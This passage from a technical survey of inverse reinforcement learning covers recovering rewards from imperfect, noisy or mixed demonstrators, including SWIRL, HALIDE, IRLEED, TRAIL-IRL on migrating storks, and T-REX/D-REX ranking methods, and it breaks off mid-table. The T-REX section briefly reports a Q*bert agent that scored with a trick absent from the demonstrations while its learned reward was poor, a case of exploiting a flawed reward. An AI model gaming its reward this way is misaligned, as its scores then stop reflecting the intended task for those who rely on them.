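The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had reason to leave after drinking. SWIRL's reward partly reflected this. In explore mode, the reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward with memory can therefore explain a change of direction without a change of goal, and the number of goals a researcher finds depends on how much memory the model allows.

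Ke and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with dopamine levels in mice wandering around an empty arena. The correlations for the five inferred modes ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so the comparison supports some modes much better than others. It is one of the few checks on such rewards that does not use the behaviour they were inferred from.

Remembering more locations soon takes a lot of computation, since two steps of history in the labyrinth already give 127², or 16,129, combinations. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* instead uses a recurrent neural network, which summarises the past in a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each goal. It can represent effects that build up, such as an agent becoming more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier.

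On the labyrinth data, this model had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. The comparison may overstate the model's advantage because the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. The goal probabilities can therefore depend on the action the model is supposed to predict.

### Students whose goals evolve

In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards*, Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2026) studied 244 university students using a probability tutor over five semesters. On 10 of 12 problems, each student chose whether to solve the problem alone, work through it with the tutor, or view a worked example. Students may change what they want from the tutor as they learn, for example by relying on examples at first and practising alone later.

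Their method, HALIDE, uses 130 features of each student's progress and works as follows:

1. Cluster short windows of each student's record, with a penalty for changing cluster between neighbouring steps. The changes that remain divide the record into segments.
2. Use EM to group the segments by the policy that best explains their choices.
3. Infer a reward over the clusters and groups, use it to adjust the penalty, and repeat.

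When fitting the policies, HALIDE gives more weight to decisions by students whose test scores improved more.

The researchers trained each method on earlier semesters and predicted choices in a later one. HALIDE predicted 77.6% of choices correctly. The best test of allowing for changing goals compares two other methods, both trained only on the students who had learned most. A method with one fixed reward predicted 67.3% of choices correctly, and THEMES, HALIDE's predecessor, which lacks the weights, predicted 72.4%.

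Dividing the records therefore seems to help, but the standard deviations across the four test semesters were 7 to 9 percentage points. THEMES also allows different students to have different policies, so its advantage does not show that individual students changed their goals. A direct test would compare THEMES with a model that gives each student one of several fixed rewards.

### Sensor errors and blocked views

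A random choice by the agent changes what happens next, while a sensor error changes only the recording. If a driver takes a wrong turn, the following positions are on the wrong road, but if the GPS misplaces the car for one reading, the next reading shows it on the original road again.

Treating sensor errors as the agent's choices distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an agent picks the better of two options 90% of the time, and the recorder reports the wrong option 10% of the time. The better option then appears in 82% of the records. At temperature 1, the inferred value gap is 1.52 instead of 2.20, so the agent seems to care less about the difference between the options than it does. With isolated choices, more data can't separate the agent's errors from the recorder's unless the recorder's error rate is known. In a sequence, the next state often shows which action the agent took.

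The remedy is to average over all the trajectories that could have produced the recording:

P(recording | r) = Σ P(τ | r) P(recording | τ), summed over trajectories τ

The last factor describes the sensor. For example, suppose a GPS unit reports the wrong one of two parallel streets in 5% of readings, and crossing to the other street and straight back has a probability of 0.1% under the current reward. A single reading on the other street is then about 50 times as likely to be an error as a real detour.

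Occlusion, or a blocked view, fits the same formula, because the sensor records nothing for the hidden steps. Arora and Doshi mention an application in which the aim is to get past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. Suppose an observer loses sight of a patroller who can take a direct path or pass a storeroom, and the current reward gives these routes probabilities of 70% and 30%. The patroller reappears after six minutes, which happens 10% of the time on the direct path and 80% of the time on the storeroom route. The probability that the patroller passed the storeroom rises to 77%. If both routes took equally long, it would stay at 30%, and the observer would learn nothing from the gap about which route the patroller prefers.

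For a reward that is linear in known features, the maximum-entropy rule changes in only one place:

gradient = average feature counts of the possible true trajectories − expected feature counts

In this average, each trajectory's weight is its probability given the recording. In the patrol example, the first term includes 0.77 of a visit to the storeroom. The algorithm must recompute these weights whenever the reward changes, because the reward affects which hidden trajectories are likely. It also needs the environment's transition probabilities, which no longer cancel.

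Forward–backward inference can average over trajectories without listing them all, by treating the state as hidden. If the goal is hidden too, each hidden value is a pair of state and goal. The labyrinth with three goals would have 381 such pairs.

SWIRL assumes that the recorded states and actions are correct. Ke and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling a share of the states and actions in simulated training data. Accuracy stayed high with less than 10% shuffled, remained reasonable up to 30%, and became unreliable beyond that. Random shuffling is a fairly mild test, however. If a camera's view left out one corner, every demonstration would lack the same information, and more data would not average out the error.

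### Information missing from the record

Averaging over hidden states requires a list of possible states, but often nobody knows what is missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, B looks like the better treatment and the doctors seem to make a mistake a quarter of the time.

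Their method assumes that the demonstrators acted almost optimally and measures how much missing information would be needed to explain their actions. It has two phases:

1. Fit one reward r(x,a) to all the episodes, using only the recorded information x.
2. Freeze that reward and add adjustments for each episode n:

rₙ(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ zₙ(k,a) exp(−‖x − μ_k‖²/2σ²), summed over k

Each point μ_k marks a region of the recorded states, σ sets the region's width, and zₙ(k,a) raises or lowers the reward for action a there. The second phase maximises the probability of the recorded actions while penalising the total size of the adjustments. Another penalty keeps the model's action values with the adjustments set to zero close to those from the first phase, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments. The average total size of the adjustments per episode measures the missing information.

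In a simulated navigation task, a hidden bit determined whether the agent turned left or right in one region. The ordinary reward predicted 67.9% of the actions there, and the adjusted rewards matched 99.6%. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size. They averaged 1.1 when one hidden bit controlled two turns and 2.7 when two independent bits did, so their size increased with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of turns.

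Benac and colleagues also removed variables from a cancer simulator and from intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure.

| Data | Recorded information | Actions matched before | Actions matched after | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer simulator | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
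| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All available variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew when useful variables were missing and hardly changed when only weak predictors were missing. This is better evidence for the method than the increase in matched actions, because the method fits each episode's adjustments to the same actions they are then used to explain. In the intensive-care data, each patient's stay has 120 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of 30 regions and four possible treatments.

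The method also cannot show that information is missing. It gives each episode its own reward and penalises differences from a shared one, much as Gleave and Habryka do for separate tasks. Doctors who had different priorities or made mistakes would also produce large differences. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data more.

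### When a short record cannot settle the question

After a change of goal, the agent usually takes several actions that make sense for the new goal. After a lapse, it resumes its old goal from where the mistake left it. After a sensor error, the recording returns to a path that the agent could have followed all along. If the recording lacks relevant information, the agent tends to take different actions in what is recorded as the same situation, often across many demonstrations. Recognising any of these cases requires looking at what comes before or after the odd step, or at comparable steps elsewhere.

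The mouse example shows how many later steps are needed to tell a switch of goal from a lapse. Suppose the mouse has clearly been seeking water, then takes m steps away from it, and the record ends. A switch of goal just before those steps is (1/9) × 4ᵐ times as probable as m lapses in a row. The factor of 1/9 is the probability of switching divided by that of not switching, and each step away is four times as probable under the new goal. After one step away, a lapse is more probable. After two, a switch is slightly more probable, and after four, the odds of a switch are 28 to 1. If the mouse moved towards its goal only 60% of the time, it would take 13 steps away to reach odds of 20 to 1. Steps on which the best action is the same for both goals don't help distinguish a switch from a lapse.

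More demonstrations improve the estimates of the rewards and of how often goals change, but do not show when the goal changed in a single short recording and may not show how many goals there are. On recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, the recurrent model's held-out log-likelihood rose steadily from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six. With four goals, the segments corresponded to recognisable phases such as grasping and carrying an object. With five or more, the segments became very short, and the new "goals" captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

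## Separating goals from randomness in choice

Two demonstrators may behave differently because they want different things or because one of them chooses more randomly. Suppose an agent values three options at 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 it picks them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2 the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The higher temperature makes the choice probabilities more even but keeps their order. It also keeps their relative spacing, so at either temperature the odds of the first option over the second equal the odds of the second over the third. An agent that values the options at 2, 1.5 and 0 has slightly different preferences, and no temperature makes those two odds equal. Choices among three or more options therefore contain some information about goals that a change in temperature cannot reproduce. This comparison isn't possible with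 two options, because they give only one ratio.

Even with three options, the choice probabilities don't determine the scale of the reward. Reward values of 1, 0.5 and 0 at temperature 1 also give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, because halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

In sequential decisions, a change of temperature alone can reverse which option an agent chooses more often. Suppose a visitor can leave by a door worth 1 or enter a room with three exits worth 0.5 each. Without discounting, the soft value of the room at temperature λ is 0.5 + λ ln 3, because a soft-optimal agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The visitor takes the door 98% of the time at λ = 0.1 but only 35% of the time at λ = 1. A model that gives all visitors the same temperature, such as Choi and Kim's mixture, could explain the difference between a visitor at λ = 0.1 and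 one at λ = 1 only by giving them different rewards.

### When the researcher knows who acted

If the data show who gave each demonstration, a researcher can estimate each person's habits from all of their demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proposes a method for this called IRLEED. It assumes a common reward θ·φ, which everyone would pursue if they judged the task correctly. Demonstrator i instead pursues (θ + εᵢ)·φ, where εᵢ is a personal bias, with their own inverse temperature βᵢ. For example, a driver who overrates motorways has a bias, and one who often misses turnings has a low βᵢ.

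The method fits all of these numbers together by maximum likelihood. Write gᵢ for demonstrator i's observed feature counts minus the counts that the current model expects from that demonstrator. The three gradients are

for θ: Σ βᵢgᵢ, summed over demonstrators

for εᵢ: βᵢgᵢ

for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ

The second rule is the ordinary maximum-entropy update applied to one demonstrator. The first sums the same differences over all demonstrators, so careful demonstrators influence the common reward more than erratic ones. The third compares the demonstrator's return under their estimated reward with the return the model predicts, and raises βᵢ if the demonstrator's return is higher.

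The first gradient is the sum of the second over all demonstrators, so it contains no separate information about the common reward. Only the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ) affect the likelihood. Suppose the reward has a single weight, for motorways, and the data imply products of 3 for one driver and 1 for another. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Common weight θ | Biases ε | Inverse temperatures β |
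|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | +1 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| 0 | +3 and +1 | 1 and 1 |

In the first row, the drivers misjudge motorways in opposite directions. In the second row, they agree, but one is more careful. In the third row, they have nothing in common. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true common reward maximises the likelihood, but acknowledge that other rewards also maximise it.

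For rewards represented by neural networks, Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on large biases, which favours explanations in which the demonstrators have more in common. In the linear model, such a penalty would not be enough, because dividing θ and every bias εᵢ by ten and multiplying every inverse temperature βᵢ by ten leaves the fit unchanged but makes a squared penalty a hundred times smaller. The result therefore also depends on the starting values and the order in which the parameters are updated. In their grid experiments, they fitted θ until it converged before updating the biases and inverse temperatures.

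Those experiments covered 121 combinations of bias and randomness, with five simulated demonstrators in each. On average, the policy from IRLEED's common reward earned 30.3% more reward than one from ordinary maximum-entropy fitting, which can only match the demonstrators' average return. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were strongly biased but chose consistently. In one example, they visited one rewarding corner too often, and the ordinary method overestimated that corner's reward while IRLEED did not. The biases were independent random draws with a mean of zero, so they tended to cancel across demonstrators. A mistake that every demonstrator makes would not cancel, so the method would probably include it in the common reward.

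Beliaev and Pedarsani also added IRLEED to inverse soft-Q learning, an existing method that treats all demonstrations alike. They tested the method with and without IRLEED on control tasks, using three biased and erratic demonstrators. With IRLEED, the learned policy's return was 1.55 times the best demonstrator's at balancing a pole and 1.28 times at landing a simulated spacecraft. Without it, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.68.

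Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of the Atari game Space Invaders played by a trained program with recordings of people playing it. IRLEED scored 910 on the combined data, compared with 755 for the existing method. On the program's games alone, IRLEED scored 768 and the existing method 754. But the people had played better than the program, and their recordings differed in colour and frame rate, so IRLEED was probably adjusting for differences between the recordings rather than for bad play. Outside the grid, they did not check whether the inferred reward was right.

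A single inverse temperature also cannot describe someone who is skilled at one part of a task and clumsy at another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, had earlier let skill vary between states. Their method, ILEED, copies actions and infers no reward. With a finite set of actions, it models demonstrator i as

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / number of actions

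where π* is the expert policy and the expertise ρᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1. The same confusion arises here. If two demonstrators go left 80% and 65% of the time, the expert might go left 80% of the time, with expertise levels of 1 and 0.5. Or the expert might always go left, with expertise levels of 0.6 and 0.3.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that the expert policy can become unique if the skills needed in different states overlap in a known way, because lowering everyone's expertise in one state then changes it in other states, where the data may contradict the change. Their proof assumes the researcher knows which skills each state needs, but in practice ILEED has to learn this from the same demonstrations.

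### Rare errors by reliable demonstrators

Some demonstrators are almost always reliable but occasionally act out of character. A single temperature for them has to be too high for the good actions or too low for the bad ones. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) instead gives each recorded action its own reliability α between 0 and 1. The probability of the action is proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where Q is the hard Q-value. An action with α near 0 is treated as almost random, so it has little influence on the inferred reward.

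To express the belief that errors are rare but may be large, they write α = exp(−γ²) and put a Laplace prior on γ (here a measure of unreliability, not the discount factor). This prior peaks sharply at γ = 0, where the action is fully reliable, and falls off much more slowly on either side than a bell curve with the same height at zero.

Suppose an agent takes an action worth 0 when another is worth 5. The probability of this choice is 0.7% if α = 1 and 38% if α = 0.1. Under a Laplace prior proportional to exp(−1.5|γ|), the posterior density at the γ for α = 0.1 is 5.8 times the density at γ = 0. Under the matching normal prior, the two densities are about equal, so the odd action would influence the reward more than under the Laplace prior.

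The fitting alternates between two steps. The algorithm first estimates how reliable each action is, given the current reward. It then samples new rewards, giving more weight to reliable actions, and uses their average. A poor early estimate of the reward can make good actions look like errors, and the algorithm then gives them less weight in the next estimate.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on grids where 10% of the demonstrations had a reliability of about 0.1 and the rest about 0.9. They used one reliability for each demonstration instead of one for each action. The method recovered the reward more accurately than either a version with a bell-shaped prior or Ramachandran and Amir's original method, and it was better at detecting the unreliable demonstrations.

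They then applied it to more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. About 10% of the training trips were obvious detours or trips without a passenger. The method again predicted ordinary trips better than the two alternatives. But a driver without a passenger is trying to find one, which is a different goal rather than random choice. Treating those trips as noise is reasonable if the aim is to learn how drivers carry passengers, but low reliability in this model can mean either an error or a goal that the reward leaves out.

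### Crossing rewards with temperatures

When demonstrations lack both the demonstrator's identity and the goal, a method has to sort them by reward and temperature at once. TRAIL-IRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues (2026), assumes K rewards and H temperatures. Each demonstration has one reward f_k and one temperature λ_h, which stay the same from beginning to end, and the pair occurs with probability ω_kh. The probability of a demonstration is

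P(τ) = Σ ω_kh P(τ | f_k, λ_h), summed over k and h

The model can combine any reward with any temperature. Shoppers in a mall, for example, might head for the electronics shop or the clothes shop, and might walk there directly or wander. That makes four kinds of shopper, but the model needs only two rewards and two temperatures to describe them. Direct and wandering shoppers with the same destination therefore both help to estimate the reward for that destination.

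TRAIL-IRL uses centred rewards of size one to remove potential shaping and joint scaling. Size is the root mean square over states and actions, with weights that the researcher chooses. For the agent that values three options at 2, 1 and 0, subtracting the average gives 1, 0 and −1, which has a size of 0.82. Dividing these values and the temperature of 1 by 0.82 gives a reward of (1.22, 0, −1.22) and a temperature of 1.22.

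Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy uniquely determines its normalised reward and temperature, unless the policy is completely random everywhere. In that case, the centred reward is zero and cannot be rescaled to a size of one.

### How long the demonstrations must be

Knowing each policy would therefore be enough, but the data come from a mixture of policies. Suppose half of a population goes left 90% of the time and the other half 60%. If each demonstration contains one choice, 75% of the records show left, as they would if everyone went left 75% of the time. With two choices per demonstration, both are left in 58.5% of the records, compared with 56.25% if everyone followed the same 75% policy. Longer demonstrations provide more combinations of choices to compare.

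The main theorem gives a length that is always enough. If T is at least 2KH|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, the distribution of demonstrations with T actions determines the rewards, temperatures and mixing probabilities, apart from the numbering of the groups. If the researcher knows only that KH is at most R, a length of 2R|S| − 1 determines K and H as well. The theorem assumes that

- the states and actions are finite, and the researcher knows the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the discount factor;
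- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the rewards are linear in known, suitably scaled features;
- the rewards all differ, the temperatures all differ, and every combination of the two occurs;
- the demonstrators are soft-optimal, each with a fixed reward and temperature.

The proof first considers infinitely long demonstrations. In each one, the fraction of time spent on each state-action pair converges, and dividing its limit by the total for that state gives the policy. Different policies have different limits, so the demonstrations form KH distinct groups, and the relative size of each group gives its mixing probability. The normalised rewards and temperatures then show which groups have the same reward and which have the same temperature.

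The second part of the proof reduces this to a finite length. The probability of any demonstration can be written as a product of matrices with KH|S| rows, one for each combination of reward, temperature and state. Comparing two such models takes 2KH|S| dimensions. Each extra step in the demonstrations either adds a dimension to the comparison or adds nothing, and once a step adds nothing, no later step can. Two models that agree up to length 2KH|S| − 1 therefore agree at every length.

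This length is sufficient but may be much longer than necessary. In a one-state example with three actions, the formula gives a length of 7 for two rewards and two temperatures. Zhu and colleagues show that demonstrations of length 3 are enough to distinguish one such model from every mixture of four normalised rewards with a common temperature. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of demonstrations, so it does not give the accuracy to expect from a real data set.

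### Fitting the model

TRAIL-IRL uses a form of expectation-maximisation. For a given K and H it works as follows:

1. Pool all the demonstrations, calculate how often each action occurs in each state, and find a normalised reward and temperature that approximately reproduce those frequencies.
2. Create many starting points by spreading K rewards and H temperatures around that solution.
3. From each starting point, update the membership probabilities and the shares ω_kh as in ordinary EM.
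4. Move each reward a step up its gradient, rescale it to size one, and keep the change only if the fit doesn't get worse.
5. Try a range of values for each temperature, again keeping only changes that don't make the fit worse.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the numbers settle, and keep the best result from all the starting points.

In step 4, the gradient for a reward is the sum of every temperature group's contribution, each divided by that group's temperature. Demonstrators who choose less randomly therefore count for more, as in IRLEED.

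To choose K and H, the method fits every candidate pair and picks the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + d log n

Here n is the number of demonstrations and d is the number of free parameters, which is K(p − 1) + H + KH − 1 for K rewards with p features each and H temperatures. With five features, three temperatures and 140 demonstrations, going from three rewards to four adds seven parameters, so the log-likelihood must rise by more than 17.3 to justify the fourth reward.

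### Tests on simulated data

The simulations used an 8 × 10 grid on which agents could stay put or move in eight directions. Each reward favoured moves towards one corner, and the temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Zhu and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times. The table shows the results with 300 demonstrations when the method was given the correct K and H. The first number is the adjusted Rand index for sorting new demonstrations into combinations of reward and temperature. The second is the reward error, which would be about 1.4 for an unrelated reward.

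| Actions per demonstration | 2 rewards, 2 temperatures | 2 rewards, 4 temperatures | 3 rewards, 2 temperatures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.34; 0.12 | 0.18; 0.12 | 0.24; 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.56; 0.05 | 0.26; 0.06 | 0.58; 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.97; 0.02 | 0.46; 0.02 | 0.88; 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 1.00; 0.01 | 0.58; 0.01 | 0.89; 0.18 |

Goals were easier to recover than temperatures. With four temperature levels, the rewards were almost exact at 1,000 actions, but the method still often assigned demonstrations to the wrong combination of reward and temperature. Adding demonstrations improved the reward estimates much more than the sorting. With two rewards, two temperatures and 10 actions per demonstration, raising the number of demonstrations from 50 to 300 cut the reward error from 0.28 to 0.12, but the Rand index, which measures sorting accuracy, rose only from 0.32 to 0.34. Ten actions are often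 too few to classify one individual, however accurately the groups are estimated.

With three rewards, the error grew once demonstrations were longer than 100 actions. At 2,000 actions, the standard deviation of the error was larger than its average, so a minority of runs probably stopped at local optima and had large errors. Long demonstrations may make this more likely by fixing the groups early.

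In a separate test with 300 demonstrations of 1,000 actions each, BIC chose the correct K and H in 90–100% of runs, depending on the true model. In the other runs, it chose one reward or temperature too many. The method's average estimates were also close to the true share when one combination of reward and temperature was rare or absent, at 1.97% for a true share of 2% and 0.18% for a true share of zero.

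Zhu and colleagues also compared the crossed model with a mixture with the same number of groups but a common temperature. With two true rewards and two true temperatures, the crossed model had a Rand index of 0.97 and a reward error of 0.02, while the common-temperature mixture had a Rand index of 0.50 and a reward error of 0.71. A method that sorted the demonstrations perfectly by goal but ignored temperature would score a Rand index of 0.50. The common-temperature mixture may therefore have found the right goals and failed only to separate steady from erratic agents.

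The comparison also disadvantages the simpler mixture more than it appears to. Zhu and colleagues prove that, given long enough demonstrations, no common-temperature mixture with KH groups can reproduce a crossed model with several temperatures, but their proof requires every reward to have a size of one. If the sizes could vary, a mixture of the rewards f_k/λ_h at temperature 1 would reproduce the crossed model exactly. The crossed model's advantage over that mixture is that it needs fewer free parameters. With four rewards, three temperatures and five features, it has 30, while a mixture of 12 unrestricted rewards has 71.

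### Migrating storks

Zhu and colleagues applied TRAIL-IRL to GPS records of white storks from south-west Germany. The data cover 79 birds and 140 "bird-years" (one bird's autumn season each) between 2013 and 2023, with one location a day and 10,343 daily moves. The researchers divided the region into 7,893 cells, each 20 km wide, and described each move as a compass direction or a stay. The reward had five features, covering the expected position the next day and whether the bird stayed.

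The model with the lowest BIC had four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). There was strong evidence for several temperatures, since the best single-temperature model had a BIC 179 higher. The evidence for four rewards rather than three was weak, because a model with three rewards and three temperatures had a BIC within 1.75 of the lowest.

| Reward | Movement it favours | Bird-years at low, medium and high temperature | Average age in years |
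|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | South-west, fairly directly | 17, 4, 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | South-west, with more stops | 0, 5, 40 | 0.96 |
| 3 | Staying in the north | 7, 44, 15 | 2.40 |
| 4 | Much further south | 0, 0, 6 | 1.02 |

Older birds were more likely to stay. After adjustment for sex and calendar year, each extra year of age raised the probability of belonging to the northern group by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the probability of belonging to the direct south-western group by 5.5 points. This agrees with earlier research in which adult storks outcompeted young ones for food at landfill sites, so older birds may have less need to leave. The model did not use age, so the pattern is useful evidence that the reward groups reflect real differences between birds. However, the confidence intervals treat the group probabilities as known, so they understate the uncertainty.

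Within a reward group, birds at higher temperatures moved less consistently. In the first group, a measure of how well their directions agreed fell from 0.80 at the low temperature to 0.49 at the high one. Birds at higher temperatures also tended to be further ahead on the route. On a scale from 0 for last to 1 for first, a bird's average position was about 0.25 higher at the highest temperature than at the lowest.

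Zhu and colleagues connect this to research on flocks, in which leading storks circle irregularly while they look for rising air and the birds behind copy them. If the same happens over whole migrations, the irregular movement serves a purpose, and the model treats it as random only because the reward has no feature for weather or other birds.

The stork data do not meet the theorem's conditions. Three of the 12 combinations of reward and temperature contained practically no birds, but the theorem requires all 12 to occur. The length it gives as sufficient is 189,431 daily moves per demonstration, or about 519 years, while the average bird-year has 74 moves. The theorem does not rule out recovery from shorter records, but the stork results depend heavily on the five features being the right ones, because the birds never visited most of the cells.

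### Weak preferences and careless choices

TRAIL-IRL normalises rewards and so, by convention, assigns all differences in strength of preference to temperature. The storks' temperatures therefore do not show whether some birds made more errors or cared less about where they went. For example, suppose one agent values three options at 2, 1 and 0, another values them at 4, 2 and 0, and both have a temperature of 1. After normalisation, both have the reward (1.22, 0, −1.22), but their temperatures are 1.22 and 0.61. The second agent appears half as random, although it differs only in having preferences twice as strong.

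The convention also affects comparisons between agents with different goals. Suppose one agent has the reward (1.22, 0, −1.22), another has (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), and both have a temperature of 1 when the researcher measures a reward's size by its root mean square. If the researcher instead uses the gap between the best and worst options, which is 2.45 for the first reward and 2.12 for the second, the temperatures become 0.41 and 0.47. The number of temperature levels that a population shares can therefore depend on how the researcher measures size. This problem does not arise within a group that has one reward, because the ratio between two temperatures is the same under any such measure.

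Separating strength of preference from carelessness requires outside information. If drivers pay tolls, for example, a researcher could assume that a pound matters equally to all of them and measure every other preference in pounds. Each driver's temperature would then also be measured in pounds. But a rich driver, to whom a pound matters less, would look more random than a poor one who chooses with the same care.

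## Rewards from ranked imperfect demonstrations

A ranking of demonstrations from worst to best is another kind of outside information, and it can reveal a goal that no demonstrator achieved. Suppose a robot that should run as far as possible covers 1 metre in one demonstration and 3 metres in another. A method that matches average behaviour, such as maximum-entropy fitting, aims for about 2 metres. If someone ranks the second demonstration higher, a reward that grows with distance explains the ranking, and a policy that maximises this reward keeps running. The better run may also have lasted longer, in which case a reward for duration would explain the ranking too. More ranked pairs can rule out such alternatives, unless the alternative quantity always increases with distance.

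### Learning from pairs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced this approach for neural networks under the name T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). The network gives each state a reward, and the predicted return R of a demonstration is the sum of these rewards. The model then assumes

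P(A ranked above B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If A has a predicted return of 3 and B has 1, the probability that A ranks higher is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual ranking, which is 0.13 if A ranked higher and 2.13 if B did. Training minimises the total loss over all pairs, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward.

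The formula describes a soft-optimal choice between two options at temperature 1, made here by the person ranking the demonstrations rather than the demonstrator. The method therefore needs no model of how the demonstrator errs. It also needs no record of actions and solves no planning problems while fitting the reward. The all-zero reward gives each ordering of a pair a probability of 0.5, so a consistent ranking is evidence against it.

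If the reward is linear in known features, each ranked pair rules out the weight vectors that would order the pair incorrectly. A randomly chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining weight vectors, so seven rule out about 99%. Real comparisons are more redundant. For example, twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but the order of 55 of them follows from the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking.

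T-REX cuts demonstrations into short snippets of equal length to get more training examples, and gives each snippet the rank of its demonstration. Some of these ranks are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch.

### How far T-REX went beyond its demonstrations

Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked the demonstrations by their true returns. The first tests used three simulated robots that had to move forwards. The table gives the distance travelled.

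| Robot | Ranked demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

In the last row, the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one, and the policy did much worse than the best demonstration. The agents also received a known penalty for using strong joint forces, but this penalty alone did not make them move forwards.

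The next tests used 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games. In a second version, crowd workers watched pairs of videos and chose the one that showed better play. The scores are from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Crowd labels that were correct | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
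| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with true rankings and in five with crowd labels. On Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking and found that the method tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. Tolerance varied across the games. T-REX did well on Beam Rider with 37% of labels wrong, but on Pong it fell below the best demonstration with 20% wrong.

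An agent can also score highly when its learned reward is poor. On Q*bert, the learned reward predicted returns poorly, but the agent scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. With demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which require navigating mazes and balancing several objectives.

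*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss where an agent cannot practise and must learn from recordings. It ranks some of the recordings, learns a reward from the rankings, and uses that reward to label every recorded step for an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 12 robot data sets and one from a video game, the learned reward gave a total score of 1,052, compared with 1,026 for the true reward. But each robot score in that total is the best of four versions, which ranked 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the recordings. When the same share is ranked in every data set, the learned reward is nearly as good as the true one, with robot scores that total between 960 and 987, compared with 992. Ranking only 5% of the recordings gave 963, though the rankings came from true returns and had no human errors.

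*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies T-REX to ranked trajectories of business AI agents and again follows it with offline reinforcement learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a related effect in language models, which can improve by training on pairs of weak responses with the better one marked, though some kinds of difference between the responses gave no improvement.

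### Rankings from added noise

Often nobody has ranked the demonstrations, or they are all about equally good. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, make a ranking by damaging the demonstrator's behaviour on purpose. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, which is called behavioural cloning.
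2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each level, run the clone, but replace its action with a random one with probability ε.
3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

If the clone usually runs 3 metres and falls sooner as the noise increases, the ranking tends to place longer runs higher, as a human ranking would. The learned reward gives little weight to features that are equally common at every noise level.

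For Atari, D-REX used ten demonstrations per game and 20 new trajectories at each of five noise levels. The table also shows an agent whose only reward was +1 for each step it stayed alive.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
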